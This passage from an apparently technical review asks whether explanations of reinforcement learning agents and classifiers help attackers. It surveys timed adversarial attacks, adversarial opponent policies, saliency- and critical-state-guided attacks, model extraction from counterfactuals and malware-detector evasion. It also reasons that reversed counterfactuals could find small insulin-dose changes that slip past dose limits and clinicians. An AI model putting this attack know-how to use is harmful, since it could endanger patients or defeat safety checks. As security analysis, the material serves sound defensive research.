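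For insulin, the trained policy's advantage over the original is small. Each test set had only 18 hours of treatment, so 53% against 44% is a difference of one or two hours, even though the researchers averaged over seven trials. However, when both policies found an improvement, the trained one offered a better trade-off between return and distance in 67% of cases for one patient and 86% for several patients.

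These counterfactuals are all upward. An adversary could reverse one and learn that a course worth 13.7 closely resembles another worth only 12.8, but that loss is less than 7% and reveals little about how to do serious harm.

If the condition G(τ′) > G(τ) were reversed, so that the return had to be lower by some chosen amount, the same formula would define the smallest change in dosing that does that much damage. This is an inference from the formula; the researchers did not pose the reversed problem, and their results don't show how small such a change would be. Worse alternatives are not hard to find. One of the three alternatives in the paper's own illustration does worse than the observed treatment, according to AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by the study's first author, Shuyang Dong. An agent that already does well presumably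 has more ways to do worse than to do better.

To solve the reversed problem, an adversary would need a simulator that fits the patient and the skill to train a policy in it. Someone with both has little need of explanations. Explanations become dangerous when a system runs the simulator for its users and lets them ask about any alternative, including worse ones. A system that returns only improvements reveals much less. Both systems give outcome explanations, which don't reveal what would lead the agent to choose the other doses.

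### Fast and slow failures

Harm also unfolds at very different speeds in the two fields. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* notes that a burst from the lander's engine changes its velocity at once and the effect soon fades, while insulin takes time to act and then keeps acting for a long time. The paper uses this contrast to explain differences in its training results, but the contrast probably also affects what an adversary could do with an explanation.

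With a robot, one action at the wrong moment can cause an accident within a second. This makes information about timing valuable to an adversary and leaves a human supervisor almost no time to step in. But if the robot avoids an accident, it can often correct itself straight away, as the TurtleBot3 did.

With insulin, a single altered dose among the 20 given in an hour would rarely be critical, because the agent can adjust later doses. But it cannot take back insulin already given, and several more doses may follow before the glucose readings reveal a mistake. Damage could therefore build up from many small changes, none of which has a large value gap by itself. An adversary would learn little about this from an explanation of a single dose, but more from one that compares whole sequences.

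The delay also makes the explanations less reliable. Each alternative covers one hour, and its return leaves out the insulin's effects after that hour, so a sequence that looks better could turn out worse in the second hour. That would mislead both a doctor trying to improve the treatment and an adversary trying to estimate how much harm a change would do.

### Who could interfere, and who would notice

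None of these studies examined who could get at the systems in practice, so this comparison is inferred from each agent's inputs. A robot that moves among people is easy to reach, since anyone who can enter the room can put down a box, which looks harmless. The robot in the memory exercise responds to its user's mood and performance, so anyone who spends time with the user has some influence over the robot.

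An insulin controller responds to a sensor on the patient's body and to information about meals. Strangers rarely have access to either. Those who do, such as relatives, carers and clinical staff, are mostly trusted by the patient and attract little suspicion. An attacker may also learn more from the controller's explanations than from a robot's. Most people can guess what a robot will do in front of an obstacle, but even a doctor will find it hard to guess how a particular patient responds to a slightly different sequence of doses.

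A clinician who approves each treatment decision would probably stop an unusual dose. That kind of review works for a drug given once a day, but an insulin controller that doses every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, and nobody will check them all. Safety then depends on automatic limits, such as a limit on the size of a dose. These are good at stopping large errors, but a counterfactual with the smallest possible distance stays close to ordinary treatment by design, so neither a limit nor a clinician is likely to catch it.

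Small changes usually do little harm, which may be enough protection. That depends on how much damage is possible within the limits, which the insulin experiments did not measure. Results from the insulin and landing tasks suggest that fixed rules, which take the choice away from the agent in certain states, can remove most of the alternatives or hardly any, depending on the task. In the insulin task, the researchers found better alternatives about as often with the rule as without it. In the landing task with one gravity setting, the share of cases with a better alternative fell from 81% to 31%. The researchers counted only improvements, so it is unknown whether the rules would remove harmful alternatives to the same extent.

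## Have explanations been used to make reinforcement learning agents fail?

Researchers have used explanations to make agents fail in games and simulators. Most of these explanations rated how much a moment or an input mattered, and in several studies the attackers computed them without help from the agent. In the clearest test, explanations raised an attacker's win rate from about 50% to about 60%. Attackers can also do a lot of damage without explanations, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers used for comparison.

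### Attacks that need no explanation

Small, deliberate changes to an image can alter a neural network's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found this weakness in agents trained on four Atari games with three learning algorithms. The attacker did not always need access to the agent's network, because changes designed for one policy also interfered with other policies trained for the same game.

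These attacks altered every image the agent received. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether an attacker could do as much damage with fewer interventions. In an episode of L steps there are 2ᴸ possible choices of when to interfere, far too many to try, so they used a shortcut. For each state s they computed

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

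the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. The attacker interfered only when c(s) reached a chosen threshold. In the video game Pong, the agent has no strong preference while the ball is far away, but it strongly prefers one direction when the ball is about to pass its paddle. At such moments the attacker changed the image so that the agent would take its least preferred action. The brightness of each pixel changed by less than 0.7% of its range.

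Across five Atari games, the timed attack lowered the agents' scores as much as an attack at every step, while interfering at only 25% of steps on average. For agents that store Q values, Lin and colleagues first converted the values into probabilities. With only two actions, this makes c(s) a simple function of the value gap:

c(s) = tanh((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / 2).

A gap of 1 gives 0.46, the coffee robot's gap of 5.7 gives 0.993, and a gap of 50 gives almost exactly 1. The measure therefore distinguishes trivial decisions from serious ones, but barely distinguishes serious ones from disastrous ones. It is even less reliable for agents that learn a policy without Q values. Such an agent might be almost certain to take one of two corridors because it is a second faster, even though the choice is unimportant.

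Lin and colleagues compared their attack with interference at every step, but not with interference at a random 25% of steps. Their experiment therefore shows that attackers can leave most steps alone, but not how much they gain from choosing which steps to attack. Suppose an episode has ten steps at which a single wrong action is fatal. An attacker who interferes at a random quarter of all steps will hit at least one of the ten 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so good timing can add very little. If there is only one such step, random interference hits it 25% of the time, and good timing makes a large difference.

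The attacker in this study could read the agent's preferences directly from its network. An explanation that reports the agent's confidence or Q values would give some of the same information to people without access to the network.

### An opponent that learns what its rival reacts to

Few attackers can alter the images an agent receives, but in a competitive game an attacker can play as the opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents by trial and error against fixed agents in simulated robotics games, with no access to the agents' networks. The opponents reliably won after training for less than 3% as many steps as the agents had. They won by moving in ways that gave the agents unfamiliar observations.

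*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added explanations to this kind of attack. In its main game, a simulated humanoid robot runs towards a finish line and the attacker's robot tries to stop it. The attacker knows what the runner observes and does, but has no access to its network. The attacker uses this record to train one network to imitate the runner's policy and another to predict its next observation. During training, the blocking robot then gets extra reward for movements that would change the runner's action a lot but its observation only a little.

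An explanation decides how much this credit counts at each moment. It is a saliency score, computed on the imitation, that estimates how strongly the runner's action depends on the blocker's behaviour. The weight is

λ = 1 / (1 + I),

where I measures how far the predicted action shifts when only the inputs about the blocker remain, each scaled by its importance. If those inputs nearly reproduce the original action by themselves, I is close to 0 and the weight is close to 1. The blocker therefore learns to disturb the runner at the moments when the runner is reacting to it.

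| How Wu and colleagues set the weight | Blocker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Saliency scores | about 60% |
| A constant | about 50% |
| No extra credit, as in the earlier method | about 50% |
| Random importance scores | about 40% |

The attacker with a constant weight is the most informative baseline for this game because it gets the same extra credit. Explanations added about 10 percentage points over that baseline. The figures are averages over eight training runs, and the researchers tried only three constants, so a better constant might have narrowed the gap.

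Random scores did worse than no scores, so a false explanation can weaken an attack. But the explanation did not have to be especially accurate. Wu and colleagues tried three saliency methods that earlier research had found to differ in fidelity, and all three led to a win rate of about 60%.

In a simulated game of Pong, the adversary won 100% of games with the new method, against 90% with the earlier one. The new method also needed less training to reach a 50% win rate: 11 million steps instead of 20 million in the running game, and 1.0 million instead of 1.3 million in Pong. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the new method also included the extra credit.

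The study shows that an explanation can help an attacker, but it does not show that providing explanations makes an agent easier to attack. The attacker computed the saliency scores from an imitation of the agent, and the results were about the same when the researchers used the agent's real network instead. This attacker would therefore probably have learned nothing new from saliency maps published by the agent.

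That conclusion depends on how easily the attacker can practise. At ten steps per second, 11 million steps is nearly 13 days of continuous play. This is feasible in a simulator, but someone attacking a delivery robot is unlikely to get 13 days alone with it. An explanation from the robot itself could then replace observations the attacker cannot collect.

Later work also uses importance scores to attack robots through their sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that sorts the entries in a robot's state description into critical and redundant ones. It gives critical entries a weight of β and redundant entries a weight of 1 − β, so with β = 0.9 it concentrates on the critical entries without ignoring the rest. The attack requires full access to the agent's network, so the attacker needs no explanations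 from the agent.

### Finding the steps that decide an episode

Saliency scores show which inputs influence an action, but an action can depend strongly on an input and still have little effect on the outcome. Critical-state explanations instead rate the steps of an episode by how much they contribute to the final result. This makes them more useful than saliency scores to an attacker who can interfere only a few times.

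Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, start with a collection of complete episodes and their final rewards. They train a model that turns each step of an episode into a number, taking into account its similarity to other steps and to other episodes. The model then predicts the final reward as a weighted sum of these numbers:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T.

The weights show which steps matter most. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so an explanation for a single episode also includes steps closely correlated with the important ones. Guo and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robotics games, and reported that its explanations could help an attacker efficiently make the agent fail.

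The method needs only the states, actions and rewards, not the agent's policy or Q values, so a patient observer who can see the rewards could produce the explanation without the agent's cooperation. But a list of step numbers is of little use if the important moment comes at step 80 in one episode and at step 140 in the next.

A step can also predict failure without causing it. When a walking robot is already falling, its state strongly predicts a bad result, but interfering then would achieve nothing. Similarly, Irfan and colleagues found that their driving agent had often made the decisive mistake before the decision they were explaining.

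Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, avoid this problem by changing the agent's actions and measuring the result. They train a second network, called a mask, that decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random different action. The mask has to keep the expected total reward as close as possible to the original:

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected total reward. Leaving the agent alone would satisfy this perfectly, so the mask must also replace at least a set share of the actions. It learns to replace actions where they make no difference. The steps at which it leaves the agent alone are the critical ones. In Pong, the agent can move at random just after it has hit the ball, but not when the ball is coming back.

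The method works without access to the agent's policy network or value estimates, but its user must be able to query the policy for its action in any state and run many episodes in which random actions replace the agent's own. A developer can do this easily, while an outsider would usually need a copy of the agent and a simulator.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to the strategy game StarCraft II. They report that its explanations have higher fidelity than those of earlier methods and are more useful for attacks. They argue that *EDGE* works poorly on long episodes, and that methods based on the agent's value estimates wrongly assume those estimates always reflect a state's importance.

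This result differs from the one in the running game, where the choice of saliency method made almost no difference, but the two attacks use explanations differently. In the running game, the explanation only adjusts a weight during millions of steps of training, and the attacker also learns from winning and losing. An attacker who uses the explanation to choose a few moments to attack has no such feedback, so a wrong choice wastes one of a limited number of attempts. Fidelity should therefore matter more to attackers with less opportunity to practise.

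Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Xian Wu, Wenbo Guo and Xinyu Xing co-wrote the saliency study, *EDGE* and *StateMask*. This overlap makes independent replications more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the results.

*xSRL* comes from a different group and is about safety violations instead of lost points. Its developers trained agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They recorded 500 episodes and summarised them as a graph in which each node stands for a group of similar states. Every node carries two estimates, one of the future reward and one of the future risk. A state counts as safety-critical if

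Q_risk(s, a) > ε

for an action a that the agent itself chooses there. The researchers then ran the agent for another 500 episodes and replaced its actions in these states with harmful ones. When they did so at a rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. (They measured safety by how much of the maximum episode length the agent spent acting safely.)

The effect is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the explanation. A separate policy, trained in advance to cause safety violations, supplied the harmful actions, and the explanation only determined where to use them. The researchers report no comparison with attacks on randomly chosen states, where forcing harmful actions on a robot that moves among obstacles would probably also do considerable damage.

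The definition may also miss some of an attacker's best opportunities, because it is based on the risk of the agent's own action. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff edge so skilfully that its risk of falling is only 1%, but a single sideways step would be fatal. With a threshold of 10%, this state is not safety-critical. A state in which the agent has already slipped would be safety-critical, although an attacker could do little to make it worse. The value gap would rank the first state above the second.

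The graph also described the agent rather inaccurately. Without interference, it predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions correctly, and its risk estimates had a normalised error of 44.5%. Under attack, it predicted only 42.8% correctly. Roughly knowing where the dangerous regions are may be enough for an attacker who can override commands, but not for one who has to predict how the agent will respond.

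### Adversaries that read an agent's internal values

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested how much an adversary gains from information inside the agent. They used a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven players. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of opponent against them. The first kind saw only the game. The second also saw the probabilities of the target's next actions and the target's estimate of how well it would do. The third saw the numbers in the last hidden layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of this.

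All the opponents with inside information beat the targets more convincingly than those without it. The two kinds that saw the hidden layer did best, playing as well after 5 million training steps as those without inside information did after 50 million. The opponents that saw only the action probabilities and the value estimate had a smaller but still statistically significant advantage (p = 0.006).

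This comparison is fairer than most because every opponent had the same means of influence, its own team. It also separates information that an explanation system might show a user, such as action probabilities and value estimates, from the hundreds of raw numbers in a hidden layer, which mean nothing to a human reader. The raw numbers helped the opponents more, so an explanation that condenses them for human readers would probably be less useful to this kind of attacker.

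In the experiment, the opponents received the information in the same step in which the target acted, so those that saw the action probabilities could partly anticipate its next move. Explanations usually come after the event, so they can help an adversary prepare for the next game but not react during the current one. The experiment more closely resembles a system that displays a robot's intentions live so that people nearby can keep out of its way.

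The tenfold reduction in training matters if access to the agent is limited. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who offer an agent through an online interface can limit how often anyone uses it. An attacker who can run 5 million steps but not 50 million would then need inside information. The researchers still see their method mainly as an advantage for defenders, because developers always have access to their agent's internal state and attackers rarely do.

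### Repairing the agent with the same findings

Most of these researchers also tried to repair agents or make them more robust. *xSRL* adds a shield, a rule that checks each action's estimated risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. The original agent doesn't need retraining. With the best of three safety methods, the same attack had minimal effect on the agent's safety.

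The repaired agents were also easier for people to understand. The researchers asked participants what an agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had acted as it did and whether it would reach the goal safely. With the full explanation graph, participants answered 77.4% of questions correctly for repaired agents, compared with 60.4% for unrepaired agents under attack. This helps users, but an adversary might also find the repaired agents easier to predict.

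Wu and colleagues retrained their agents against the opponent that had beaten them. The retrained agents won more than 95% of games against that opponent in both the running game and Pong. But they became poor players against ordinary opponents, winning only 16.3% of running games and 41.4% of Pong games. The researchers suspect that the agents saw too little ordinary play during retraining, and they propose mixing the two kinds of opponent, which they had not yet tested.

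*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2022), an earlier version of the football study, examined whether adversaries with inside information are more useful in training. The researchers trained two kinds of simulated walking robot while adversaries disturbed their movements, then tested the robots without adversaries under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction.

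| Training | Average reward, HalfCheetah robot | Average reward, Hopper robot |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Adversaries without inside information | 914 | 645 |
| Adversaries with inside information | 1,019 | 716 |

Training with the better-informed adversaries gave the highest average for both robots, but only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. The test measured how well the robots coped with changed physics, and an agent that copes with a slippery floor won't necessarily withstand a deliberate attack.

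### From importance scores to counterfactuals

None of these attackers received the kind of answer that a counterfactual explanation system gives a user. *StateMask* comes closest, since it tests what would happen if the agent acted differently. But it replaces the agent's action with a random one, while a counterfactual outcome explanation describes what would happen if the agent took a particular alternative action.

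This difference can change which moment an attacker would choose. Suppose an agent has ten alternative actions in each of two states. In the first state, nine are harmless and the tenth loses 50 points, so a random alternative loses 5 points on average. In the second, every alternative loses 8 points. A score based on random actions ranks the second state higher, but an attacker who can choose the action would do far more damage in the first. An outcome explanation about the 50-point alternative would reveal this.

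Another attack, by Lin and colleagues, also involved no explanations, but it shows how such knowledge might be used. The attacker wanted to lead an agent to a particular future state. It trained a model to predict the images that would follow a sequence of actions, and used the model to find a sequence that ended near the target state. It then altered the images the agent received so that the agent took the first action in the sequence. After that, the attacker planned again from the new state. The prediction model provided the same kind of information as an outcome explanation. The altered images got the agent to choose the planned action, which is what an adversary might hope to do with a state explanation.

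For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in the other two, which Lin and colleagues attribute to enemies that appeared at random and made the predictions less accurate. If they are right, the attacker could still influence the agent in those games but knew too little about what its actions would lead to. Better information about outcomes should then have helped, and good outcome explanations are one possible source of it. (The targets were states that random actions had reached, and not necessarily harmful ones.)

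There is even less direct evidence that state explanations help an attacker. The attacker in *xSRL* overrides the agent's actions, so it has no use for such explanations. In the running game, the attacker needs to influence the runner's choice, but it learns how through practice. The closest test is still Remman and Lekkas's single attempt to crash their small robot, which failed.

In a game or simulator, an attacker can also repeat an episode thousands of times, receive an exact score and identify the current state precisely. Someone attacking a robot in a hospital corridor can do none of these things. This probably makes attacks harder in general, but it might also make explanations more valuable, since they could replace some of the practice an attacker would get in a simulator. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

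A direct test would give four groups of attackers the same channel of influence and the same small number of interventions against one agent. The first group would get no explanations, the second would get importance scores, and the third could query the agent's counterfactual explanation system through the ordinary user interface. The fourth would get false counterfactuals, like the random scores in the running game, to check that any advantage comes from the content of the explanations. Comparing the third group with the first would measure the harm that counterfactual explanations add, and comparing it with the second would show whether they are more dangerous than importance scores.

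## What do attacks on classifiers show about counterfactual explanations?

Researchers have already made part of this comparison for classifiers, measuring how much more attackers achieved with a model's counterfactual explanations than with its decisions alone. The counterfactuals let attackers copy a model with far fewer queries. In other tests, a different kind of explanation helped attackers evade malware detectors.

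### The same search for two purposes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong, like the altered images that made the Pong agent move its paddle the wrong way. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same search can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. It starts from an input x and looks for another input x′ that minimises

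d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y),

where d and d′ are distances, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y is the output the searcher wants and λ sets the balance. The method that Olson and colleagues used for their Space Invaders images has this form.

Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing under different names. Freiesleben disagrees, mainly because a model must misclassify an adversarial example but may well classify a counterfactual correctly. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9. He also describes a woman who is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have approved it if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. If she gets a raise and pays off a loan,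 the bank will be right to approve her. If she instead gets approved by claiming two extra pets on the form, she has tricked the bank.

The other difference is how close the changed input must be to the original. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve the attacker. An explanation that isn't the closest can mislead its reader. If it changes the applicant's gender as well as her salary, when changing her salary would have been enough, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. Unnecessary changes don't matter to an attacker, who may even prefer a larger change because adversarial examples further past the point where the output flips work more often on other models.

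For an agent, the equivalent of an adversarial example is a change that alters its choice without removing the danger, such as making a wet floor look dry. Such changes are probably easier to find for some agents than for others. Freiesleben argues that a search among images mostly finds adversarial examples, because there are far more possible images than realistic ones and a model is unreliable on images unlike its training data. When the input is a few meaningful features, such as income and age, the search more often finds inputs that the model handles correctly. If he is right, explanations of a robot that steers by camera would contain more changes that an adversary could use to trick it than explanations of an insulin controller that reads three numbers.

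### Copying a model from its explanations

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose income is above a secret threshold between $0 and $100,000. An attacker who sees only the bank's decisions can start by asking about an income of $50,000. The decision shows whether the threshold is above or below that amount. Each answer halves the remaining range, so the attacker can find the threshold to within $100 in ten questions.

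If the true threshold is $41,200 and the bank explains its decisions, the attacker can apply with an income of $30,000 and learn from the refusal that $41,300 would have been enough. That one answer nearly reveals the threshold. It is $100 too high because programs that generate counterfactuals usually go a little past the boundary to make sure the output changes. The robot in the memory exercise revealed a frustration threshold in much the same way.

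Most models use many features, so the boundary between their outputs is a complicated surface rather than a single number. Attackers therefore train a copy on the model's answers. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether an offender will reoffend within two years, and whether a credit-card customer will default. The service returned a decision and one counterfactual for every record the attacker sent. The attacker then trained the copy on both the records and the counterfactuals.

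The researchers measured how often the copy and the original network gave the same answer for new people. They call this "fidelity", but "agreement" is clearer because the fidelity of an explanation is a different quantity. In the results below, the attacker did not know the original network's design.

| Task | Agreement, decisions only | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
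|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 89.0% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Reoffending | 85.0% (1,192 queries) | 89.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| Credit default | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 96.9% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

Copies trained on as few as 100 counterfactuals agreed with the original classifiers more often than copies trained on thousands of decisions without explanations. Knowing the original's design made little difference to the attacker's results. Agreement rose further when the service returned several counterfactuals for each query.

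However, the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because both decisions-only copies had apparently learned to give everybody the same answer. The copy for the income task classified 76.06% of people correctly, but around 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always answered "no" would have done just as well. Similarly, the copy for the credit task was right 77.86% of the time, and about 78% of the customers did not default.

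Counterfactuals prevent this because each one comes with the opposite answer, so the copy is trained on equal numbers of both. Aïvodji and colleagues mention this balance as a strength of the attack. But an attacker without explanations could get some of the same benefit by giving the rarer answer more weight in training. A baseline attacker that did this would have narrowed the gap, but the results don't show by how much.

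The attacker in these tests also had realistic records to send. On the income task, an attacker who knew only how common each value of each feature was could still reach about 93% agreement with 1,000 queries. One who made up people entirely at random reached only 84% to 86%, not much better than the 81% that always answering "no" seems to achieve.

### Asking about the counterfactual

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a weakness in this way of training a copy. If the attacker has only a refusal at $30,000 and an approval at $41,300, the copy will probably put its threshold about halfway between them, at $35,650, which is $5,550 too low. More queries would correct the error, but each one costs money or risks detection.

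Wang and colleagues instead send the counterfactual back as a new query. The bank approves the applicant with an income of $41,300 and explains that it would have refused at $41,100. The two incomes are equally far from the threshold, so the threshold is halfway between them, at $41,200.

They prove that for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, one such pair is enough to make a perfect copy. For example, suppose a bank approves applicants if

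3x₁ + 4x₂ > 50,

and refuses one with x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 1, whose total is 25. The nearest point on the boundary is (10, 5). The explanation goes slightly past it, to (10.3, 5.4), and the counterfactual for that point goes back to (9.7, 4.6). The midpoint, (10, 5), gives the attacker a point on the boundary. The difference between the two counterfactuals, (0.6, 0.8), has the same 3:4 proportion as the weights. From two explanations about one applicant, the attacker has learned how the bank will decide about everybody.

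The proof assumes that the explanations minimise straight-line distance and go equally far past the boundary in both directions. Many methods are designed to change as few features as possible. Such a method would leave x₁ unchanged and raise x₂ to just over 7.25, because x₂ has the larger weight. The attacker would then learn one point on the boundary and which weight is larger, but not the exact weights. In the experiments on real data, the attack also worked less well with distance measures that favour changing few features when the attacker had few queries.

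Wang and colleagues tested their method on neural networks for two artificial datasets and three real ones, about credit, home-equity loans and house prices. They ran each attack 100 times at each number of queries. With few queries, their copies agreed with the original networks more often than copies made by the other attacks, including the one by Aïvodji and colleagues. The differences between all the attacks shrank as the number of queries grew, because an attacker can also make a good copy from enough decisions without counterfactuals. Counterfactuals therefore mainly reduce the number of queries the attacker needs.

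The method needs explanations in both directions, from refusal to approval and from approval to refusal. Banks mostly explain refusals, and few approved customers ask what would have led to a refusal. Wang and colleagues admit that such requests are uncommon, and they list one-way explanations as a possible defence. This defence would be harder to apply to an agent. Unlike approval and refusal, "turn left" and "turn right" aren't a good and a bad result, so a system that explains what would have made a robot turn right will normally also explain what would have made it turn left.

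### Getting past a detector

A copy can also help an attacker find inputs that the original misclassifies. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, studied a more direct use of explanations for this purpose. They attacked eight models, seven that detect malicious Windows programs and one that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker knew which features each model used but not how it worked.

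The researchers first altered inputs without using any explanation. They then repeated the attack, using an explanation of the model's correct answer to select the features to alter. These explanations were factual rather than counterfactual, and came from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that weight each feature by its contribution to a decision.

Before the attacks, the eight models had an average accuracy of 96.1%. The unguided attack reduced this to 21.5%, a drop of about 75 percentage points, and the attack guided by explanations reduced it to 8.1%, which is 13.4 points lower. The extra loss from explanations ranged from 0.4 points for one neural network to 28.9 for a model based on decision trees. Four of the five models that classified programs by their behaviour ended at zero accuracy.

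Even poor guidance seems to have helped the attacker. For one model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), about half of the guided changes still favoured the correct answer according to the explanations, but the model's accuracy fell from 18.6% to zero. As in the simulated running game, the attacker could succeed despite mistakes, here because they could make many changes to each input.

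Amich and Eshete altered only the lists of features that describe the programs and did not build working programs to match. Some of the altered lists may not correspond to any program that runs and still does harm. The attacker also didn't depend on published explanations, since LIME and SHAP need only a model's answers to queries. The experiment therefore shows little about the danger of providing explanations.

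A counterfactual should be more useful than a list of weights for evading a detector, because it gives a complete set of changes that is enough to alter the output. Freiesleben's distinction still applies, though, because if the changes would make the program harmless, the detector is right to let it through and the attacker gains nothing. Amich and Eshete did not test counterfactuals, so it is unknown how much more these would help an attacker.

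### Copying an agent

A policy that chooses between a few actions is also a classifier, with situations as inputs and actions as outputs. A state explanation shows where the policy switches from one action to another, much as a loan explanation shows where refusal changes to approval. The extraction results should therefore apply to such a policy, at least for one decision at a time.

Attackers can also copy an agent just by watching it. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did this in CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. They recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps from each of three agents, trained with the algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO2. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so 1,000 steps can be as few as two episodes. Each copy learned from the recorded steps and then practised in its own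 version of the simulation.

The researchers used the copies in two ways. In the first attack, an adversary learned when to make the original agent take the action that the copy rated worst. The adversary intervened only 6 to 11 times per episode on average, but the agents lost 478 to 491 of the 500 points they could have earned. Copies made from 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as copies made from 5,000, and for two of the three agents, the adversary needed fewer interventions with the smaller record.

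For this attack, the researchers assumed that every intervention succeeded. In the second attack, they tested whether altered sensor readings that changed the copy's action also changed the original's.

| Agent | Successful changes per 500 steps, copy from 1,000 steps | From 2,500 steps | From 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

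The amount of observation mattered a great deal here. The DQN copy made from 1,000 observed steps was good enough to time an attack, but the inputs that fooled it almost never fooled the original. This is probably because the right timing depends mostly on the physics of the pole, which the adversary could study in the simulation, while the inputs that change an agent's action depend on that particular agent. If so, an attacker who has a simulator but has seen little of the agent would gain more from state explanations than from outcome explanations.

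CartPole is an unusually easy target, though, because it has only two actions and a few wrong pushes are enough to topple the pole. Behzadan and Hsu also didn't compare their timed attack with random interventions, which might have done well too.

### Why one counterfactual reveals less about an agent

A loan model makes one decision per application, but an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose a copy of the agent agrees with the original on 95% of decisions, about the level that Aïvodji and colleagues reached on the income task. If the errors were independent, the copy would predict 20 decisions in a row correctly only 36% of the time, and 100 in a row 0.6% of the time. In practice, an early error can also take the copy into situations the original would never have entered, where its later predictions are of little use.

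An attacker may need to predict the agent's decision in only one critical state. But a copy's agreement with the agent is averaged over ordinary inputs, and critical states are often rare. A copy could agree with the agent 99% of the time and still be wrong in the critical states.

Some agents also choose their actions partly at random. For them, a state explanation can show only where one action becomes more probable than another. In the closest such state, the two actions are almost equally likely, so an adversary who recreated it would get the desired action only about half the time. To get it more reliably, they would have to change the state more than the explanation shows.

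Other agents choose their actions from a continuous range. For example, the policy of the small robot that Remman and Lekkas tried to crash can set any speed between two limits. Such a policy has no boundary between actions for a counterfactual to reveal. Each command an observer can measure also carries much more information than a yes or no, so explanations should save an attacker fewer queries here than with a loan model.

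An attacker may also be unable to create the state that a counterfactual describes. A loan applicant can type any income into a form, but an attacker has to change a robot's situation physically, and some states may be impossible, like some of those generated in the bike-sharing simulation. An attacker could use an impossible state to improve a copy of the policy, but not to bring about the agent's choice directly.

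Explanations may still reveal weaknesses in an agent that observers rarely see. A competent agent avoids danger, so recordings of its behaviour show few situations in which it would fail. A system that answers questions about hypothetical situations can cover those too. Someone might watch the coffee robot for months without discovering that it relies on the warning sign, but a faithful state explanation could reveal this straight away.

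## Does the threat apply to agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can explain in plain language why it acted and what would have changed its decision. An adversary can learn something from these explanations, but less than their fluency suggests. In the test closest to a comparison of attackers with and without explanations, an observer given a model's explanation of one decision made 11% to 37% fewer errors about similar decisions. An explanation written by a different model reduced errors nearly as much.

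### Explanations anyone can ask for

Someone can get an explanation from a language-model agent just by asking, whereas Olson and colleagues needed an image generator to explain their Space Invaders agent, and Remman and Lekkas needed a genetic algorithm. If the answer is unhelpful, they can ask about a different alternative or ask what causes a factor they can't influence. The robot in the memory exercise allows similar follow-up questions, but only because its designers built a causal model first.

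However, nothing ensures that the answer matches the agent's behaviour. The genetic algorithm ran the robot's policy on every candidate arrangement, whereas a language model simply writes its counterfactual, and usually nobody runs the agent on the altered situation to check the answer. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that developers rarely build such checks into agent workflows. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), asking for an explanation may influence the decision, and the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice.

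An adversary can tolerate some errors, though. Take the agent with 20 decisions, 2 of them critical, and an adversary who can force one bad action. Suppose the agent's explanation points to a critical decision with probability p and otherwise to a minor one. The expected loss is

50p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 49p.

An adversary who picks its timing at random causes a loss of 5.9, so the explanation helps that adversary if it is right more than 10% of the time. But an adversary who can already guess one critical decision from common sense causes a loss of 50, and would do better to ignore any explanation that is sometimes wrong.

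### Models that misjudge their own decisions

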